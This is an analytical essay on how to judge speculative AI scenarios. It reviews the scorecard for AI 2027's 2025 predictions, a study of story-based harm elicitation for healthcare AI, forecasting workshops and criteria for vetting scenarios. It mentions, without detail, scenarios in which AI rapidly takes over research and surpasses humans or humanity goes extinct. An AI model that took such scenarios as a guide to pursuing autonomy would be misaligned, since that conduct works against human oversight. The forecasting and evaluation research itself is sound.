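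Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, such as American limits on chip exports to China, which he predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. That verdict is generous, and the blogger who gave it had just written a scenario with Kokotajlo. Collier was also impressed. However, Kokotajlo says his predictions about chips were not quantitative enough for anyone to judge how wrong they were.

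### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made accuracy their stated goal in *AI 2027* and included far more numbers. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. It has two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down. The writers chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, although their median estimate was somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the five writers, argues that specific claims are worth making even when each is unlikely.

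The writers' own organisation marked the predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Some of the results were:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the middle of the year | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
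| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, so a year's worth of events would take about eighteen months. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the writers averaged by category instead of counting every prediction equally, which would have given 75 percent.

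The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the most important measure was how much AI speeds up its own development, which was at only 17 percent of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, and the newsletter added a correction.

Predictions without numbers are harder to score, because parallels are easy to find if loose matches count. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written by a forecaster who had contributed to the project, lists an "unnerving" number of parallels with real events. Some are close. In the scenario, training an AI to write code also makes it a good hacker, and Anthropic described its Mythos model in nearly the same terms in April 2026. FutureSearch also compares the scenario's sidelining or firing of people sympathetic to AI safety in May 2027 with the Pentagon declaring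 Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. This match is loose, since the real event involved a whole company rather than a few employees and came fifteen months earlier.

Assessments of the scenario have also changed over time. In January 2026, Večernji list's *Vodeći stručnjak za umjetnu inteligenciju produljio rok mogućeg uništenja čovječanstva* relayed a report in *The Guardian* that Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had dismissed as fiction. But by April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

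Then in November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

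Others read the evidence differently. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario projected, and that the gap grew between June and October. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over eighteen months superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting world events), AI experts and the public all underestimated how fast AI would progress, the opposite of the mistake in the February grades.

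The boldest claims in *AI 2027* are about 2027 and later, so nobody can check them yet. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that the scenario is two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions in the first story don't show that the second will happen. Lifland expects some evidence to distinguish the two views before then, but agrees that it may not be obvious.

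### Why a day is harder to check

The AI Futures Project could calculate a pace because its scenario has dates and quantities throughout. A critic can tell a product that arrives six months late from one that never arrives. Nadia's story, about the AI court that rules against her oven supplier, has only one date, March 2034, so nobody could tell in 2030 whether it was on schedule. If the first such court opened in 2037, the story would have been wrong about the date but right about the court, and nothing in it shows how much weight to give each.

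Most of a day also goes unrecorded. Revenue appears in company accounts, but no statistical office will report whether librarians hurry widowers at the terminal. Measured accuracy therefore tests only part of a scenario, even when the scenario is a chronicle. The AI Futures Project can check a company's value to the nearest hundred billion dollars, but a school board might care more about whether pupils with AI tutors stop talking to their classmates.

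### Is accuracy the wrong test?

Many foresight practitioners would object to judging scenarios by whether they come true. Ducatel and colleagues wrote of futures that "can (but need not) be realised", and wanted their scenarios to start a debate. A scenario can also turn out wrong because people heeded its warning. If a council reads about Joan's queue and buys enough terminals, for example, the queue never forms.

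Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) argue in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that societies are open systems, in which new causes keep appearing and people change their behaviour in response to events. Short-range forecasts can work because little has time to change, but over longer periods any list of possible outcomes is incomplete. On this view, the purpose of scenario planning is to stop managers from assuming that the future will resemble the past, and a story can do that without coming true.

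This objection is a good reason not to fail an exploratory story for getting a date wrong, but a weaker reason to ignore the outcome altogether. If Joan's queue never forms because capable AI became cheap, a council that spent its budget on terminals prepared for the wrong problem. The objection also doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, whose writers asked readers to judge its accuracy. Anyone who says that stories should help people instead of predicting events needs evidence that they do help.

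### Stories about healthcare AI

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* looked for that evidence. The researchers collected 38 ideas for consumer health products, such as estimating heart rate with a phone camera, from *Wired*, product descriptions and medical papers. GPT-4o turned each idea into ten situations with different users, patients and settings. Each specified what the AI could do, who would use it, whom it would affect, the context, a benefit, a possible harm and how things could go wrong.

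A language model then acted out each situation, playing all the characters and writing their thoughts, actions and speech separately. A "world agent" worked out what each action led to. In one example, Dr Patel opens a tool for assessing stress across cultures. The tool gives a score of 7.3 out of 10 and flags that the patient may be masking emotion in what it labels a Southeast Asian style. Jordan sees the score and becomes hesitant. Finally, the model condensed the record of each simulation into a five-sentence story.

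In the rival method, a model filled in a five-sentence template in one step. Two graduate students compared 100 pairs of stories for each model and method, and agreed fairly well, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.73. The researchers also tested their own method with parts removed. With GPT-4o as the judge, stories by the model Gemma beat a fixed set of template stories 91 percent of the time. Removing the world agent, which works out the consequences, lowered this to 73 percent. Removing the role-playing, which gives the characters voices, had a smaller effect, lowering it to 85 percent.

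#### What readers did with the stories

The researchers next asked 45 people to fill in a form describing an AI system's intended use, benefits and possible harms. Beforehand, one group read no stories, a second read stories of benefit and harm, and a third discussed such stories online with simulated experts. Two annotators then sorted the harms into 17 types and the benefits into 18.

People who had read nothing concentrated on three types of harm: damage to health or wellbeing (32.3 percent of answers), loss of services or benefits (24.2 percent) and invasion of privacy (22.6 percent). The other groups spread their answers more widely. The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy:

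H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into type *i*. H is zero if every answer is of the same type and rises as the answers spread out. Raising 2 to the power H converts it into something easier to picture, the number of equally common types that would give the same spread:

| Group | Harms: entropy | Harms: equivalent number of types | Benefits: entropy | Benefits: equivalent number of types |
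|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No stories** | 2.33 | 5.0 | 2.41 | 5.3 |
| **Read stories** | 2.93 | 7.6 | 3.24 | 9.5 |
| **Discussed stories** | 3.70 | 13.0 | 3.87 | 14.6 |

All the differences between groups were statistically significant. Only the group that discussed the stories brought up cultural harms, political harms and violence aided by technology. That group also named a wider range of benefits, so the stories didn't just make people more pessimistic.

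It's less clear that the story form itself helped. No group read the same harms in a plain list, which might have worked equally well. The discussion group did much better than the group that only read, but discussing a list with simulated experts might have helped too. Some answers may only repeat what people had just read or heard.

A far-fetched harm raises entropy as much as a serious one, so more variety also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. The two annotators agreed only moderately about which type an answer belonged to (kappas of 0.44 for harms and 0.40 for benefits). Most participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers measured only immediate reflections, so it is unclear whether thinking of more kinds of harm would change what a designer later builds.

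### Experiments on scenario planning

Researchers have run few experiments on whether scenario planning works. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, few of which have been tested for effectiveness. They attribute this partly to suspicion of experiments. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how an organisation behaves. Other sceptics argue that it is misguided to look for a single cause, because outcomes in complex systems rarely have one.

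Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the world is complex but don't think this rules out experiments. A scenario exercise has many steps, and its overall effect also depends on the organisation and the people taking part, but researchers can still test whether one step does what its advocates expect. They can then look for the same effect with different people and tasks, which is called a conceptual replication. A cause that operates only under some conditions would show up in only some of these tests.

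The later experiment that asked people for "surprising" or "plausible" outcomes did this for a single instruction, but didn't test whether wider ranges led to better decisions. The experiments with personal stories and letters from 2050 didn't show that anyone planned better, either.

Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out a possibility in detail can show him that it is more plausible than he had assumed, or that it has plot holes he can't fix. While writing the 2021 essay, he began to wonder for the first time what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings. This helped him as the writer, but readers may not benefit in the same way.

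In 2025, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of experiment, which they call science fiction science. Researchers would simulate a future technology, assign people at random to different versions of it, and measure what they do. To test Joan's library, researchers could give some people forty minutes with a very capable AI and others as long as they liked, then see which problems each group brought. This would replace some of the writer's guesses about behaviour with observations. But people who know they are in a simulation may act differently, and a single session can't reproduce habits that take years to form.

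### Do higher scores go with better outcomes?

None of these studies shows that stories with higher rubric scores are more accurate or more useful. *Telling Speculative Stories* comes closest because it includes both ratings of stories and a test of their effect on readers. But it doesn't report whether people who read higher-rated stories thought of more harms. Its ratings showed which method produced the preferred stories, and its user study compared people who had read stories with people who hadn't.

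Coons compared well-written scenarios with poorly written ones, but measured how real they felt to readers, not what readers did afterwards. The AI Futures Project checked its predictions against events, but didn't compare the results with any earlier score for realism or writing quality. The two scenarios about Dana's days have no date, so they can't be checked against events, and Modarresi Tehrani didn't test them on readers.

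## How could the stories be judged better?

Climate modellers have vetted more than 1,500 scenarios about energy and warming by listing the specific problems with each one, rather than giving it a mark out of four. Other people ask whether the actors in a scenario would behave as described, ask forecasters to assess its events, or check who helped write it. These approaches find faults that a single mark hides, but they need some adapting to suit a story like Dana's.

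### Flags instead of marks

The IAM Consortium, an association of research teams whose computer models link energy, the economy and the climate, uses three kinds of check:

- *Historical vetting* compares a scenario's figures for past years with the records. If its figure for coal in 2015 is more than 20 percent too high or too low, for example, the scenario fails.
- *Feasibility checks* raise a medium or high concern if a technology grows much faster or slower than current projects and market forecasts suggest.
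- *Sustainability checks* raise a concern if the scenario would do harm outside the climate, such as leaving people with too little food.

Each check comes with a reason and a threshold. For example, a nuclear plant takes at least five years to plan and build, so any plant that will be running in 2030 should already be public knowledge. The International Atomic Energy Agency's highest estimate of nuclear capacity in 2030 is 461 gigawatts. A scenario that exceeds this by more than 10 percent (over 507 gigawatts) raises a high concern. Someone who disagrees can dispute the building time or the estimate, which is easier than disputing a realism score of 2.5.

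The IAM Consortium explains that the results also mean different things. A scenario that fails the historical check has become impossible. One with a feasibility concern could still happen but would need unusual rates of growth, and one with a sustainability concern is undesirable. If a scenario leaves out a figure, the feasibility and sustainability checks return "not assigned". The same entry would suit the power source of Emil's AI tutor, which the story doesn't give.

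Only 162 of the 1,500 or more scenarios passed the tests of feasibility, plausibility and sustainability, according to slides from the Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Short term Validation of Scenarios* (2026). The slides also conclude that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding it substantially. That conclusion depends on where the experts set the thresholds. Scenario Compass' *Guided Exploration*, part of a website for exploring the vetted scenarios, calls the assessments "expert judgments, not objective facts" and lets users set their own limits. The checks can also go wrong. The solar capacity reported for several models was far too low to produce their electricity output, so the consortium downgraded some of its high concerns to medium.

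Most of these checks are hard to apply to fiction, mainly because they need dates, quantities and records. There are no published market forecasts for AI mayors, for example. Limits based on current projects will also flag many surprising scenarios, but a flag does less damage than a low score because the scenario stays in the collection with a note attached.

### Asking what happens next

In the AI Futures Project's October 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Turner and Kokotajlo propose that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw, but writing one shows only that the policy meets a minimum standard.

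As they work, the writers keep asking whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. For example, countries that sign a treaty to slow down AI will probably look for ways out of it, because without it they would be racing. The writers also ask what would happen if an assumption failed, such as if alignment were much harder than expected or the head of an AI company secretly wanted to be a dictator.

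The method changed one of its inventors' own plans. They wanted a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they thought governments should do first. This is only one success, and the inventors report it themselves, but they identify the exact fault the method exposed.

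These questions are useful for judging stories too. In Nadia's story about the AI court, the supplier would have a strong reason to write contracts that keep complaints out of it. To keep the court in the story, the writer would need to add a law against such contracts or make the supplier too careless to think of them.

A reader of the essay objected that political leaders often act on ego or whim, citing American tariffs. Turner and Kokotajlo partly allow for this, since they accept that actors may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, but they want the scenario to make the reason explicit. A judge of fiction should be at least as flexible, because Joan the librarian would be a poor character if she never acted against her interests.

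They also admit that a scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles and doesn't show which details the writer is sure of. Writing one in detail can make the writer more confident while leaving gaps in the reasoning. A judge who works through a story in the same detail might become overconfident too. The test also can't settle every argument. Turner and Kokotajlo doubt that legal liability would restrain a company that is racing a Chinese rival with an AI it can't trust. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different scenario, in which liability might work well.

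### Putting a story to forecasters

In 2023, Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a world that stops developing AI at about the level of GPT-5 to one in which humanity is extinct. Experts listed developments that would make each scenario more likely and ranked them. The organisers then wrote forecasting questions about policies that could affect the twenty or so highest-ranked developments. About twenty people took part, and on average five or six of them answered each question.

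Many of the questions were about how one event would affect another. The median forecast was a 10 percent chance that the United States would, by 2025, limit the computing power used to train AI, and a 30 percent chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. Writers often have a disaster lead to a new law. These forecasters thought a disaster would make such a law more likely, but that it still probably would not pass by 2025.

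Such questions need careful wording. Under the workshop's definition, a disaster would count as a moderate AI catastrophe if it led a single minister in one of five powerful countries to express concern in public. The 80 percent chance the workshop gave such a catastrophe by 2030 is therefore less alarming than it sounds.

Nobody can ever check a forecast about a path the world doesn't take. In Metaculus' question *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, the forecast date for AGI was May 2030 if the labs did so and April 2028 if they didn't. They didn't, so Metaculus annulled the May 2030 forecast. A story about a world in which the labs had constrained capabilities would be just as impossible to score.

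In 2025 the Foresight Institute launched a separate project, also called AI Pathways, and published two scenarios, one about powerful AI tools that stay under human control and one about decentralised technology. Metaculus then posted questions about milestones in each, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments rather than the most accurate forecasts. Rewarding comments makes sense for a scenario set in 2035, because critics can give their reasons long before anyone knows the outcome. One reader of the announcement disputed the scenarios claim by claim. He wrote that batteries that could run a neighbourhood for days are too expensive, and that most scientists would rather specialise than pursue several careers.

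A good record of predicting milestones may not show whose larger story to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk in the institute's tournament on threats to humanity. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests one reason. Two people can expect the same results on AI tests but disagree about how much those results show about progress towards human-level AI.

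### Who took part

The methods so far judge the finished scenario, but a judge can also ask how people produced it. In *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, Crawford and Wright (2022) judged both the scenarios and how people produced them, using 213 scenarios, nearly all from the first half of 2020.

They judge process by whether affected people took part, the team used a structured method, and the team revised the scenarios as events unfolded. They judge content by whether there are several scenarios, different forces interact, powerful people pursue their own interests, and readers learn what they could do. Two independent raters classified every scenario separately, then met until they agreed on everything, so the results don't show how often they disagreed at first.

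The scenarios did badly on process:

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Outsiders wrote the scenario without the people or organisations it was about | 77% of scenarios |
| Members of an affected community wrote the scenario themselves | None |
| Decision-makers from the affected sector or area took part | 25 scenarios, from 5 publications |
| The organisation returned to its scenarios during the first wave | 5 organisations |

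Organisations that returned to a scenario didn't always improve it. The accountancy firm PwC published new data in June but repeated its two scenarios from May word for word.

Results for content were mixed. About 63 percent of the scenarios explored possible futures without favouring a desired one, which Crawford and Wright count as a strength in a crisis. But 76 percent were simple snapshots, often a paragraph or a few bullet points. Only 16 of the 43 publications (37 percent) suggested any action. The paper gives this figure as 7.5 percent, which is 16 publications divided by 213 scenarios.

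Crawford and Wright compared the most common words in two groups of scenarios to show what participation adds. The Economist Intelligence Unit's 48 general scenarios often used "countries", "global" and "oil". Scenarios written with decision-makers used words such as "patients", "students" and "staff". But these scenarios were about hospitals, schools and universities, so they would probably have used those words whoever wrote them. Crawford and Wright also couldn't find out whether any scenario had influenced anyone, so the study doesn't show that a better process led to better decisions.

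A story also doesn't show how it was written, so a judge has to ask the writer. Britain's Government Office for Science makes this easier. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* includes research on how the public saw the scenarios, and its *AI Scenarios 2030* updates those scenarios to reflect new developments. The public responded to the original scenarios but does not seem to have helped write them, which is a weaker form of participation.

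### Dana's town meeting, scored again

In the more cheerful of Dana's two days, the meeting takes place by hologram at two in the afternoon. Mayor Byte offers floating parks, and Luna whispers that the city has already prototyped the trampolines. Dana turns down Zen gardens with meditation robots.

The 55-word scene makes at least six claims. The table rates the evidence for each on the scale used by Wiek and colleagues, from 1 (theory or early signs) to 6. The scene doesn't name the city, so no claim can score above 4, the rating for something that exists elsewhere under similar conditions.

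| Claim | Physically possible? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Residents meet by hologram** | Yes, if a headset or screen counts | 4 for video meetings |
| **An AGI chooses what residents vote on** | Yes | 1, although AI already helps people draft plans |
| **The city can put parks on the river** | Yes | 4, since small floating parks exist |
| **A park has anti-gravity zones** | No, unless this means trampolines | None for anti-gravity, 4 for trampolines |
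| **Residents vote on city projects** | Yes | 4, since some cities do this |
| **Luna can see unannounced city plans** | Yes | Not assigned, because the scene doesn't explain how |

The anti-gravity zones, if taken literally, would make the whole scene unrealistic, but a writer could fix them in a few seconds. The AGI's power over the ballot deserves more attention, because it has little precedent and the scene depends on it.

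#### Parks and votes

Target 11.7 of the SDGs aims to give everyone access to safe, green public spaces, especially women, children, older people and people with disabilities. The scene touches on the subject but doesn't show progress towards the target. It leaves out whether the parks are free and whether someone in a wheelchair could get onto them. Dana votes for the option that is probably worse for her older neighbours.

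Target 16.7 is for responsive, inclusive, participatory and representative decision-making. Residents vote, but they can't reject both parks or propose something else, and the scene doesn't mention who chose Mayor Byte. One of the UN's indicators for this target is the share of people who *believe* that decision-making is inclusive and responsive. That share might well rise with Dana's excited neighbours, and would probably fall in the gloomier story, where Dana feels that the vote is mere compliance.

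Yet an AGI controls the ballot in both stories, and the gloomier meeting is better in one respect, because its AGI instantly assesses each proposal's effects for voters. There is no mention of this in the cheerful one. A single alignment score hides these details, and so did the choice of goals, because Modarresi Tehrani labelled the gloomier meeting with climate action and decent work.

#### Who loses, and who could object?

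The scene doesn't show any of the people who could lose out. A meeting at two in the afternoon excludes anyone who can't leave work. Residents who wanted the money spent on housing can't vote for that, and people who row on the river may lose part of it. Dana's neighbours may not have an assistant with inside information, as she does.

Turner and Kokotajlo's questions show that the story also leaves out what Mayor Byte gains from any of this. Mayor Byte has a reason to offer trampolines and put off the sewers if the city judges it by turnout. If residents had chosen the gardens, the city might have prototypes of those too, or it might have expected to get its way. The scene also includes nobody who could overrule Mayor Byte if it ignored the result.

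Forecasters could help with one part of this by estimating the chance that, by the end of 2035, a city of more than 100,000 people will hold a public vote on options that an AI chose and no official could change. Such a vote would make Mayor Byte's role more credible, but wouldn't show whether residents enjoyed voting.

The scene would do poorly on process by Crawford and Wright's standards, because Modarresi Tehrani interviewed no residents or officials. People who attend real planning meetings might have pointed out that somebody always objects.

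#### A separate reader for the prose

The person who checks the physics shouldn't also judge the writing, since someone annoyed by the anti-gravity could easily judge the jokes too harshly. Suppose that Ruth, from the invented contest, reads the scene without seeing the table. She might praise its pace and Luna's whisper, but find it flat because everybody is happy and Dana gets what she wants. Tomas might reply that an angry resident would spoil a comic scene. Using separate readers keeps the prose from affecting the other results, but Ruth and Tomas may still disagree about the writing.

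#### What still depends on judgement

The judge has to decide what counts as a claim. A judge who combined "an AGI chooses the options" and "residents vote" into "the city holds a vote" would miss the scene's biggest problem. Judging a scene by a list of claims can also reward vagueness. If Mayor Byte had offered only "new parks", the scene would have passed the physics check but been less interesting. Marking missing information as "not assigned" makes vagueness visible, but the judge still has to decide how much it matters.

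The checks don't show how much each one should count, either. One judge may forgive impossible physics in a comic scene but not the absence of wheelchair users, and another may feel the opposite. A city council can leave the weighting open and use the notes to ask better questions about its own votes, but a contest with one first prize has to decide on it.

Checking every claim would also take a long time. At this rate, a whole day might contain fifty claims, so the 144 entries in the 2022 worldbuilding contest, with two stories each, would have contained about 14,400. Checking them at five minutes each would take 1,200 hours. Judges could instead check one scene from each story by the twenty finalists, which would take about twenty hours.
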